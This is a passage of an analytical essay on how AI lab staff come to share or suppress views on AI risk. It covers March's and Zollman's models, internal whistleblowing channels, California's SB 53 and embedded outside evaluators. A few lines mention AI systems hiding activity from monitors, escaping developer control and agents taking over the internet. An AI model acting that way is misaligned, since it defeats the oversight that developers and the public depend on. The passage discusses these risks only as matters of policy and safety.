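A smaller group told Sun views that no lab would publish. One person at a conference complained that everyone was worried about humans after AGI, while he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Another influential figure said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what happened to people next year. Sun stresses that this is not the common view inside the labs, and some of these people may not work at one. But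 such an opinion contradicts OpenAI's published position that people must remain in control, so an employee who held it would have good reason to keep quiet at work.

Sun also found that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley for someone so pessimistic and passive that they would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. She worries that the label discourages ambitious young people from working on safety, though she thinks technical safety research has suffered less because prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. The opinions people withhold therefore depend on who is listening. McCain withheld an optimistic opinion from an interview about Anthropic, but might withhold a pessimistic one at a party of startup founders. A newcomer who moves between both groups could come away from each with the wrong idea of what its members think.

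An off-the-record talk is a better guide to private belief than a press interview, but the speaker still has an audience. Some of Sun's subjects were her friends. Others had just met her, knew her as a journalist who wrote about the strange beliefs of AI researchers, and might have given her the answers she seemed to want.

A survey can protect employees better than a journalist's promise can. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965. In one simple version, each employee secretly flips a coin before answering the question "Do you think this lab should stop training larger models?" After heads, they answer truthfully, and after tails, they say yes regardless. A yes doesn't reveal anyone's view, because the coin may have produced it. If 65% of the staff say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the remaining 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so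 the real share of doubters is about 0.15/0.5, or 30%. With 400 respondents, the coin would double the margin of error on that 30% compared with a direct question, to about 9 points either way. The method also relies on staff believing that the coin protects them, and those who distrust their employer may not believe it.

### What testimony from leavers is worth

Without such surveys, most of what the public knows about private doubt at the labs comes from the few people who quit. Even if fifty people had resigned from Anthropic in protest, they would be only about 1% of its staff, and their testimony would be compatible with almost any spread of opinion among the rest. People who quit and speak publicly are also unusual, since most people who dislike an employer's strategy stay, or leave without posting about it.

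They are much more useful as witnesses to particular facts. The contracts at OpenAI became public because former employees talked and documents confirmed what they said, and it didn't matter how typical those employees were. Coxon's report that senior people are more frightened than they sound is partly this kind of evidence, since Marks supported it from inside. Coxon's judgment that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes is an impression of what other people were thinking, though he had more than two years there to form it. He had only a few months to form his impression of Anthropic.

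Coxon's sacrifice is evidence that he means what he says. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could benefit from a rival's embarrassment, but this poorly explains his posts because they attacked OpenAI too.

It is less clear how much the labs shaped Coxon's views. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon was already worried about AI when he arrived. Goertzel says that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, and received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation close to effective altruism. Goertzel is hostile, some of his evidence is second-hand, and a scholarship doesn't prove what its holder believes. He accepts, though, that Coxon's fear seems sincere. If Goertzel is right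 about the timing, Coxon is weak evidence that seeing a lab from inside makes people afraid. It would also mean that Coxon kept his view for more than two years among colleagues who, by his own account, mostly did not share his sense of the stakes.

People who leave a lab also join or form new groups, which have house views of their own. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic within weeks. According to Goertzel, Coxon told TIME that the AI Futures Project inspires him and that he hopes to do similar work. Lifland and his colleagues there favor pausing AI research as soon as possible, but Coxon wrote in his thread only that a temporary ban might prove necessary. If Coxon is calling for an immediate pause a year from now, he may have thought harder about the question, or he may have taken on the outlook of his new circle, much as newcomers do at a lab.

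Former employees who left for ordinary personal reasons, such as a partner's job in another city, would be a better sample than those who resigned in protest. Researchers could ask them to estimate AI risk at departure and again a year later. Those who now work in other industries would be especially informative. If their estimates moved back toward their new colleagues' views, and no news explained the change, then at least part of their belief at the lab was what Kelman called identification.

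## What an organization loses when newcomers agree too fast

When an employee hides a doubt, or drops it without good reason, colleagues lose the chance to find out whether it was right. A recruit who adopts the organization's view may be acting sensibly, since the organization usually knows more than they do. But if all recruits do this within weeks, the organization will end up with staff who can tell it only what it already thinks. James March simulated this problem on a computer in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991).

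### March's simulated organization

The model represents reality as 30 yes-or-no questions with randomly set answers. Each of the organization's 50 members answers yes, answers no or has no opinion on each question. These beliefs also start out random, so the average member is right about ten questions, wrong about ten and undecided about ten. The organization also has a "code", the beliefs built into its procedures, norms and rules. A lab's house view is a code of this kind. At the start, the code contains no opinions.

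In each round, wherever the code contains a belief that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's belief with probability p₁, the rate of socialization.

The code also learns from the members who have more right answers than it does. On each question, let *k* be the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code, minus the number who agree with it. If *k* is positive, the code switches to their majority view with probability

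1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ

where p₂ is the code's rate of learning. Suppose p₂ is 0.5 and five members know more than the code. If four of them disagree with it about a question and one agrees, *k* is 3 and the code changes with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. If they split three to two, the probability is only 0.5.

Nobody in the simulation observes reality. Members adopt the beliefs in the code, including its mistakes, and the code takes on the beliefs of the best-informed members, including their mistakes. The organization still learns, because those members are right more often than the code. Eventually the code and all the members hold the same beliefs, and nothing changes after that, even if some of those beliefs are false.

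### Slow learners and ignorant recruits

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. The organization ended up knowing the most when the code learned quickly from members who were slow to copy it. Copying the code makes a member better informed, because the code is more accurate than the average member, but the code can improve only by learning from members who still differ from it.

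Suppose a recruit disagrees with the code on ten questions. If p₁ is 0.1 and the code stays the same, the recruit will still disagree on about nine after one round and about six after five. If p₁ is 0.9, only about one disagreement will be left after the first round. The recruit was probably wrong on most of the questions where the disagreement disappeared, but any correct views among them had hardly any time to influence the code.

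A mix of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. Most of the gains from this variety came from the slow learners but went to the fast ones. March points out that individuals therefore have no obvious incentive to learn slowly. An employee who keeps questioning the lab's view is in a similar position, since they put up with the awkwardness while everyone benefits if they are right.

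March then let members leave at random and replaced them with recruits who had random beliefs. The recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, so turnover lowered members' average knowledge. Turnover also made the code less accurate when socialization was slow, but moderate turnover improved the code when socialization was fast. Long-serving members knew more, but the code already contained most of what they knew. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's simulation, likewise reports that a little turnover offsets the harm from fast socialization, and that letting members experiment freely helped a great deal, up to a point.

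In another version, each answer had a 2% chance of flipping each round, so about half would flip at least once within 35 rounds. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then got worse until it was no better than guessing, because members had come to agree and nobody was left to correct it. When 10% of the members left each round, the code stayed moderately accurate.

This version is the closest to AI, where a good premise can go out of date. A recruit who had never read *Core Views* might immediately ask whether Anthropic could now rely on deep access to another lab's models instead of building its own, a question that might not occur to someone who learned the company's strategy from the essay.

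### From forty people to 5,300

March warns that turnover helps much less if recruits already think like the organization. Suppose 40 of every 100 qualified candidates doubt some part of a lab's house view, and the lab's socialization rate is 0.9, meaning each doubter it hires has a 90% chance of adopting its view in one round. If the lab hires 100 candidates at random, about four will still have doubts after one round. If its interviews screen out all but five of the doubters, the expected number falls to 0.5.

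In 1991, J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll built a model that simulates how well an organization's members fit its culture as people are hired, learn from others and leave. They expanded on it in their book *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2006). They found that growth, hiring and departures are central to shaping a culture, and lead to surprising results that a study of socialization alone would miss.

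Anthropic has grown extremely fast. Vendrov remembers it having about forty people when he joined in late 2022. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, gives 85 for the start of 2023, so either Vendrov's number is a little low or the company was already growing very fast. It had 300 employees later that year and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

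During growth like this, a company's culture depends heavily on whom it hires. Suppose that Anthropic's 2,500 employees in February 2026 scored an average of 0.9 out of 1 for fit with its culture, and that nobody left as 2,800 more arrived. If the recruits averaged 0.6, the company's average would fall to 0.74. If careful interviewing raised the recruits' average to 0.85, the company's would fall only to 0.87, even if nobody taught them anything, but those recruits would also bring fewer new opinions.

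Former staff say Anthropic has had trouble keeping its safety-conscious culture. By Harrison and Carroll's measure, that would be a failure. In March's model it could be an advantage, if the recruits know something their colleagues don't. But the model covers only beliefs that are true or false, and recruits who care less about safety may simply have different values.

Departures can also make an organization more uniform. Carroll concluded from the model that managers can build a harmonious organization after a merger by making clear to some employees that they don't fit in, so that they choose to leave. He cautioned that this result depends on the model's specific assumptions, according to an article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2006). March's model suggests another reason for caution, because the people who don't fit in may be the ones the organization could learn from.

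OpenAI lost a group of dissenters when Anthropic's founders left. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders went mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Because people who disagree can move to another company, the AI industry can keep a range of views even as each lab becomes more uniform. This helps only if the labs are willing to learn from each other, and Zarkesh thinks that distrust between them makes this harder.

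### Four doctors and some bad luck

People can also agree too fast because they share their evidence too freely. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how in 2007 with an example of four medical researchers (Zollman, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*). They put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each tests only the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but each of these two gets a disappointing result. Such a result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

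If all four share their results, everyone's odds fall by a factor of (0.4/0.6)², and their credences become 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again, and work on the old treatment can't reveal the mistake. The chance of this is 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other researcher's result, their credence would have fallen only to 0.56, so they would have run another trial and might have discovered that the treatment worked.

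Zollman then simulated larger groups. Researchers arranged in a ring, each hearing only from two neighbors, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who all heard from one another, but they took much longer. In a ring, a run of bad luck discourages only a few people, but good results also spread slowly.

Something similar could happen at a lab that drops a safety method after two disappointing experiments. If everyone there has heard the results and stopped working on the method, the lab will never learn that the results were bad luck.

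Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that this argument for restricting communication works only in a narrow range of cases. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock and colleagues varied that gap, the size of the group and the amount of data. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

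Larger groups also had less to gain from restricting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original gap between the two options, the ring reached the right answer every time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, and the connected group took 20. Restricting communication helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, little data and two options almost equally good.

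Even in those cases, Rosenstock and colleagues think other remedies are better than hiding good data. Researchers can demand more evidence before they drop a theory, or some of them can keep testing it after others have lost interest. Their results do support Zollman's broader point that a research community needs a period in which its members disagree. They also cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some researchers are biased and only want to persuade others. In that model, the honest researchers did better when they were more connected, which is a reason for lab staff with a financial interest in their employer to keep exchanging views with outsiders.

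### When nobody knows who is right

March's code improves because the simulation contains the right answers, which make it possible to identify the members who know more than the code. A lab can similarly identify its better forecasters on questions that will soon be settled, such as how well its next model will perform. But it can't yet tell whose estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is best. Both a 5% estimate and a 30% one are compatible with no catastrophe happening, and if one does happen, it may be too late to learn from it.

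This removes much of the benefit of slow socialization. Suppose the house view is wrong about one question, and only 5 of 50 staff have the right answer. If those five are the only staff who know more than the code overall, *k* is 5 and the probability that the code is corrected is about 0.97 (1 − 0.5⁵). If nobody can tell who knows more and the lab follows the majority, the other 45 outvote the five and the mistake remains.

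Labs therefore have to judge people by other qualities, such as seniority, technical success or skill in argument. If these qualities are unrelated to being right about catastrophe, slow socialization preserves a variety of opinions without making the house view more accurate. If leaders think people who agree with them have better judgment, they will listen mainly to people who have nothing to add to the house view.

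March's argument is therefore strongest for factual claims that events will test, and much weaker for estimates of catastrophe and for strategic premises such as the race to the top. Slow agreement still helps in those cases, because if good evidence arrives, somebody at the lab will have thought seriously about the alternative. A record of accurate short-term forecasts might also help show whose opinion on catastrophe deserves attention, but nobody knows how well skill at short-term forecasting carries over to estimating catastrophe.

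March's model also assumes that the code has access to what members really believe, so slow socialization helps an organization only if the remaining doubters say what they think. Vendrov doubted Anthropic's strategy for months, which made him a slow learner in March's sense. But whenever he kept quiet, the company could learn no more from him than from someone who agreed.

In one respect, labs are better off than March's organization. Their staff run experiments, and a surprising result can start a new disagreement among people who had agreed. Zollman's researchers also collect evidence, so his model better fits the choice between technical safety methods. Some young areas of safety research probably have the few researchers, scarce data and similar-looking options that make early agreement risky. But nobody can run even one trial of whether Anthropic's existence lowers total risk, and changing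 how people communicate can't make up for that missing evidence.

### What quick agreement is good for

New staff should accept much of what their colleagues tell them right away. A new engineer, for example, shouldn't take months to decide whether to report a security breach. In March's simulation, too, fast learners knew more than slow learners until everyone's beliefs converged.

Agreement also saves time. *Birds of a Feather* (Van den Steen and Li, 2020) describes culture as a direct substitute for strategy in guiding decisions. People who share premises can often predict what their colleagues will do and act without asking. A team of ten that debated four premises for fifteen minutes each before every planning meeting would spend ten hours of staff time per meeting. Anthropic's staff have little attention to spare, since Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees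 would need half their work week to read everything their AI agents produce.

Speed matters more when a decision can't wait. If Amodei is right that AI agents may be able to take over the internet within a year, a method that finds the right answer after 1,977 rounds could be too slow to help. A team that has already agreed on what counts as an emergency can stop a training run in an afternoon. Managers can also entrust sensitive work sooner, and with less checking, to people they believe share their aims.

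March used a second model to study competition. In that model, well-coordinated organizations tend to perform better on average and more reliably, but when there are many competitors, they are less likely to come first than organizations whose results vary more. A lab that cares more about avoiding disaster than about winning should value that reliability. But agreement doesn't protect a lab from a mistake that all its staff share, which can affect every project at once.

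Most of these benefits require people only to work from the same assumptions, not believe them, so a team can coordinate quickly and still learn from members who doubt them. Trust is harder to build this way, because colleagues may be slower to rely on someone who works from the organization's view but says openly that it is probably wrong.

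## Practices meant to keep internal dissent alive

Real employees who have doubts must decide whom to tell and consider what might happen to them if they do, whereas the doubters in March's simulation never have to speak up. AI labs, former staff and California's legislature have tried to reduce the personal risk of speaking up. How much each practice can achieve depends largely on the kind of dissent it covers.

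### Three kinds of dissent

An employee can report that the company has broken a rule, warn that something is dangerous, or disagree with the strategy itself.

| Kind of dissent | Example | What could show that the employee is right | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a broken rule | "We released the model before finishing the tests our policy requires" | The policy and the test records | A compliance officer |
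| Warning of a danger | "This model can hide what it is doing from our monitors" | Experiments on the model | A safety team or a regulator |
| Disagreeing with the strategy | "The world would be safer if we stopped building frontier models" | Nothing that anyone can observe soon | The chief executive and the board |

A complaint can change category when a company rewrites its rules. In January 2026, an Anthropic employee who thought the company was training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards could have reported a breach of its scaling policy. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause a few weeks later, the same employee could only warn of the danger or argue that the new policy was a mistake.

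Disagreement about strategy matters most for an organization's shared view, because events rarely expose errors in a premise such as the "race to the top". Formal channels cover this kind of disagreement least.

### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Under its current responsible scaling policy, Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of the policy by name or anonymously. They can choose to send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they can send it to a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter.

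Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something would count as a breach. This may be the most useful part of the reporting system for newcomers, who often can't tell a violation from normal practice. Anonymity protects people less on a small team, where a manager can guess who reported a skipped test if only three people knew about it.

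Anthropic has not published how many reports it receives from staff. In October 2024 it disclosed several small breaches of its own rules, including a set of evaluations it finished three days late. It said it had found them by reviewing its own compliance and did not mention any staff reports.

The same policy also gives staff a less obvious way to disagree about strategy. Anthropic asks them to comment on each draft of its regular risk report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other developers would create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report too.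 An employee who thinks that claim is wrong can therefore send a written objection to the people who can act on it. However, Anthropic asks mainly for weaknesses in method and missing evidence, not for views on whether the company should exist.

### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct, such as fraud or deliberately breaking a safety rule, from "AI Safety Concerns", which include any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Staff can raise either kind anonymously, and the company forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone.

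The definition covers even an employee who thinks OpenAI should not train its next model at all, but the review is much narrower. The compliance team consults experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If not, it can take the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. If so, it can treat the matter as a business or policy decision and take it no further. For example, if someone writes that racing to build superintelligence is reckless, the team could correctly find, without anyone having to answer the argument, that the right people had decided, because Altman and Brockman have considered it and chosen to continue.

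OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is a reasonable rule for a compliance department, which can't judge whether a company's strategy is right. But a recruit who reads the policy in their first week learns that disagreements about strategy belong in ordinary conversation, where colleagues and managers will know who raised them.

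AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged this policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab had published, and found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. At that time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies. AIWI also found no way for employees to appeal an outcome they disagree with, and no figures on how often staff use the system or what happens when they do. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days of the report, but it sets no deadlines for AI safety concerns.

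AIWI advises staff to consult a lawyer before reporting anything serious, even internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That share doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator. If 95% of all whistleblowers told their employer first, that group would make up about 95% of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

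### From the "Right to Warn" letter to California law

The 13 current and former lab employees who published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024 wanted protection outside the company as well. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Stars and Stripes (2024) summarized their reasoning: AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and the law barely regulates them, so insiders have to hold them accountable. AI News listed the four principles that the letter asked companies to accept:

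1. They will not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate against such criticism.
2. They will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

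In a passage quoted by Windows Central, the signatories limited the last principle themselves, accepting that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for giving few details of any danger, although the confidentiality agreements they were protesting could explain the lack of detail.

The labs have adopted parts of the first two principles. Anthropic now promises that no agreement with staff will stop them from raising safety concerns publicly, and OpenAI has its anonymous line. No frontier lab is known to have accepted the fourth principle. OpenAI (2026) repeated when it published its policy that current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

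Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred companies that develop frontier models from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the state's law on frontier AI or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

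Both terms have narrow definitions, which appear in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

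- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees are protected when they report a violation of the law, but only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear how many employees are covered. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have qualified. Tech Policy Press criticized the definition as too narrow, while Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, thought the state could correct much of the problem by interpreting it generously.

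The rules on proof are more favorable to employees. An employee who sues need only show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, either through a permanent workplace notice that new staff also receive or in writing every year. Some recruits will therefore learn during onboarding that they are allowed to report their employer to the state.

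The law does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. It also would not help much with a general warning, because an employee who told the attorney general that AI might cause a catastrophe would be repeating what Anthropic has told investors. The attorney general could do more with a specific fact, such as a test result the company had hidden. Starting in 2027, the state must publish anonymized yearly figures on these reports, which will give the first indication of whether anyone uses the law.

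### Outside evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists what they could do, including observing models during training, checking safety commitments, identifying blind spots and speaking directly to employees. An employee with a doubt could therefore explain it, including the confidential details, to an informed person who doesn't work for Amodei.

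The next month Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

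In November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the work, which took 11 weeks between August and October and began before Amodei made his promise. METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

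METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but from METR rather than from Anthropic.

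SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a shared center that also hosts some of them. Funding could also tie evaluators to labs. Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluations, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

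Embedded evaluators are newcomers too, and months inside a lab could lead them to adopt its views. Anthropic compares them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture of deference. One supervisor told him about seeing examiners begin to side with a bank within three weeks. A lab could reduce this risk by replacing the evaluators every few months, but each new team would need time to learn how the lab works.

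Evaluators can test factual claims in a lab's view of AI risk, such as how much AI speeds up research, but nobody has asked them to judge whether Anthropic should be developing frontier models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A few weeks after METR published its assessment, Anthropic delayed its next training run, but nobody has said that the assessment was the reason.

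### Disagreeing with the strategy under one's own name

An organization can give its staff a formal channel for disagreeing with its strategy. The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, and diplomats can still use it to send objections to foreign policy directly to senior officials, who are supposed to reply. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, and his colleagues sent one of the first dissents, protesting their government's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. The objection reached senior officials, but the Nixon administration kept its policy and recalled Blood.

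The nearest equivalent at the labs is open argument with leaders on Slack, which both OpenAI and Anthropic allow. Staff can use it for all three kinds of dissent. The threads also leave a record, so a recruit can find colleagues who criticized the strategy, got a serious answer and still work there, and learn from this that disagreement is safe. But everyone, including the people who decide on promotions, can see who wrote what. No public account describes a Slack argument that changed a lab's strategy, though such an argument might well never become public.

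Some staff criticize their employer in public. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who later challenged Amodei, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted his private messages for its legal fight with Elon Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become a frightening power instead of a virtuous one. He said that speaking up might put his whole career at risk.

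OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied to Calvin that his organization had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI had fair questions about who was funding it. Achiam kept his job. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded the small mission alignment team and made him its "chief futurist." Outsiders can't tell whether this was a promotion, a demotion or an ordinary reorganization.

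In his case, OpenAI tolerated one sharp post from a fairly senior person, about a legal tactic rather than whether to build superintelligence. A year later it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who say that their former colleagues are now afraid to disagree. At Anthropic, Hubinger called extinction a real possibility in September 2026 and kept his job, but his chief executive shares that view. A better test of tolerance would be whether an employee who publicly argued that Anthropic should stop training frontier models still had influence there a year later.

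### Assigned critics and real ones

An organization that can't find dissenters can assign people to dissent. In 1986, the management researchers David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups of business students to analyze a company's strategy. In devil's advocacy, half the group proposed a plan and the other half attacked it. In dialectical inquiry, the second half also built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two halves then argued until they agreed on which assumptions to keep. The remaining groups discussed the case until they reached a consensus.

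Judges rated the recommendations from both kinds of structured conflict higher than those from consensus, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing good assumptions to light. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more willing to work together again, so a manager who judged the methods by how people felt afterward would choose consensus.

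In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a real dissenter with groups that had an appointed devil's advocate. They tested three kinds of devil's advocate, varying what the group knew about that person's own opinion. The real dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three. People may take an objection less seriously when they know that somebody has to make it, and they can also tell themselves that they have considered the other side.

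The two studies are compatible, because one compared appointed critics with no critics and the other compared appointed critics with sincere ones. At an AI lab, where people can lose their jobs, the main advantage of a devil's advocate may be that the role gives a doubter permission to speak. Both studies used short laboratory tasks without that risk, so their results may not reflect this benefit.

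Dialectical inquiry seems better suited to an untested strategic premise. At Anthropic, for instance, one team could defend the claim that safety research requires the company to have its own frontier models, while another designed the best research program it could with deep access to another developer's models. New staff should be on the second team, since they have had less time to learn the standard answers. The lab would learn most by choosing people who really doubted the premise, but it would first need to identify them.

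### Two departures from OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* called the team one of the company's most high-profile safety teams. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

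Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Brockman, in a statement that Altman also signed, said there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI. The company said it would spread the team's work across its research groups.

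This dispute was partly about priorities, on which leaders can reasonably overrule a team. But OpenAI had also publicly committed to a specific figure, 20% of computing power, and if Fortune's sources were right, it missed that figure. If the company had treated the commitment as a rule, a staff member could have reported the shortfall as a broken promise, and an auditor could have checked it. An announcement on a website doesn't usually count as a rule, so the shortfall became part of an argument about strategy, which the team lost.

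Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. WIRED reported that December that his parting message to colleagues described a growing tension in the economic research team between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Unnamed sources also told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about harm to the economy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was also putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said that the team's work was rigorous and that OpenAI had expanded its scope since hiring a chief economist.

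Cunningham complained about which questions researchers could pursue and publish, and none of the formal channels handles that kind of complaint well. Leaving a study unwritten breaks no rule, and gradual job losses are not a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 because the law's definition requires a single incident. Cunningham took his skills to METR when he left, so a lab's loss of a dissenter can strengthen the organizations that check it.

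Both cases come from people who lost an argument and left. An employee whose objection changed a decision has no reason to write a farewell message about it, so failed dissent is probably overrepresented in the public record.

### Speaking out or persuading colleagues

Lab staff who think the whole industry is on the wrong course disagree about what to do while they work at a lab. Researchers argued about this online after several lab employees gave public interviews. One side wanted safety researchers to say briefly in any podcast appearance that the situation was crazy and that the world would do better to stop. They thought listeners who hear only cheerful technical talk conclude that the scientists have things under control. Some elected officials had apparently noticed that few people inside the labs ever asked for a halt. One participant guessed that a dozen respected people at a single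 lab could make this opinion acceptable to voice there.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that such remarks would do more harm than good. Companies allow interviews on the understanding that staff will not create embarrassing headlines, and their communications departments often insist on the right to edit podcasts. Someone who ignored this would probably keep their job but lose permission to give interviews. The greater danger was that executives would see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them on technical decisions. He preferred a well-argued internal memo or comments in company-wide Slack channels. He also advised audiences to assume that anyone who speaks for a large company is holding something back.

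A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind came to think that quiet persuasion changes little and can reinforce the taboo against speaking out, because most people in an organization watch what others will say instead of acting on their own beliefs. While at OpenAI, he had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, even during a period when he hardly minded whether he stayed.

Events since then have partly tested both positions. The Google DeepMind researcher said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked all labs, including their own, to stop. In July 2026, more than a thousand signed a statement on pacing AI, and in September several well-known researchers described the danger bluntly without losing their jobs. This suggests staff could speak more freely than they had feared. But the statement asked for tools for slowing down, not a halt, so the researcher's prediction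 may still be right.

The two approaches also fail in different ways. A public remark can backfire, but anyone can see whether the person made it and what followed. Someone who works quietly from within may achieve more, but may also spend five years preparing for influence that never comes, and can easily mistake that preparation for progress. Zarkesh published his case against Anthropic's strategy only after he had left. An employee who chooses to persuade from within could write down which decisions they expect to change by next year, and what they will do if none of them changes.

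### How to tell whether a practice works

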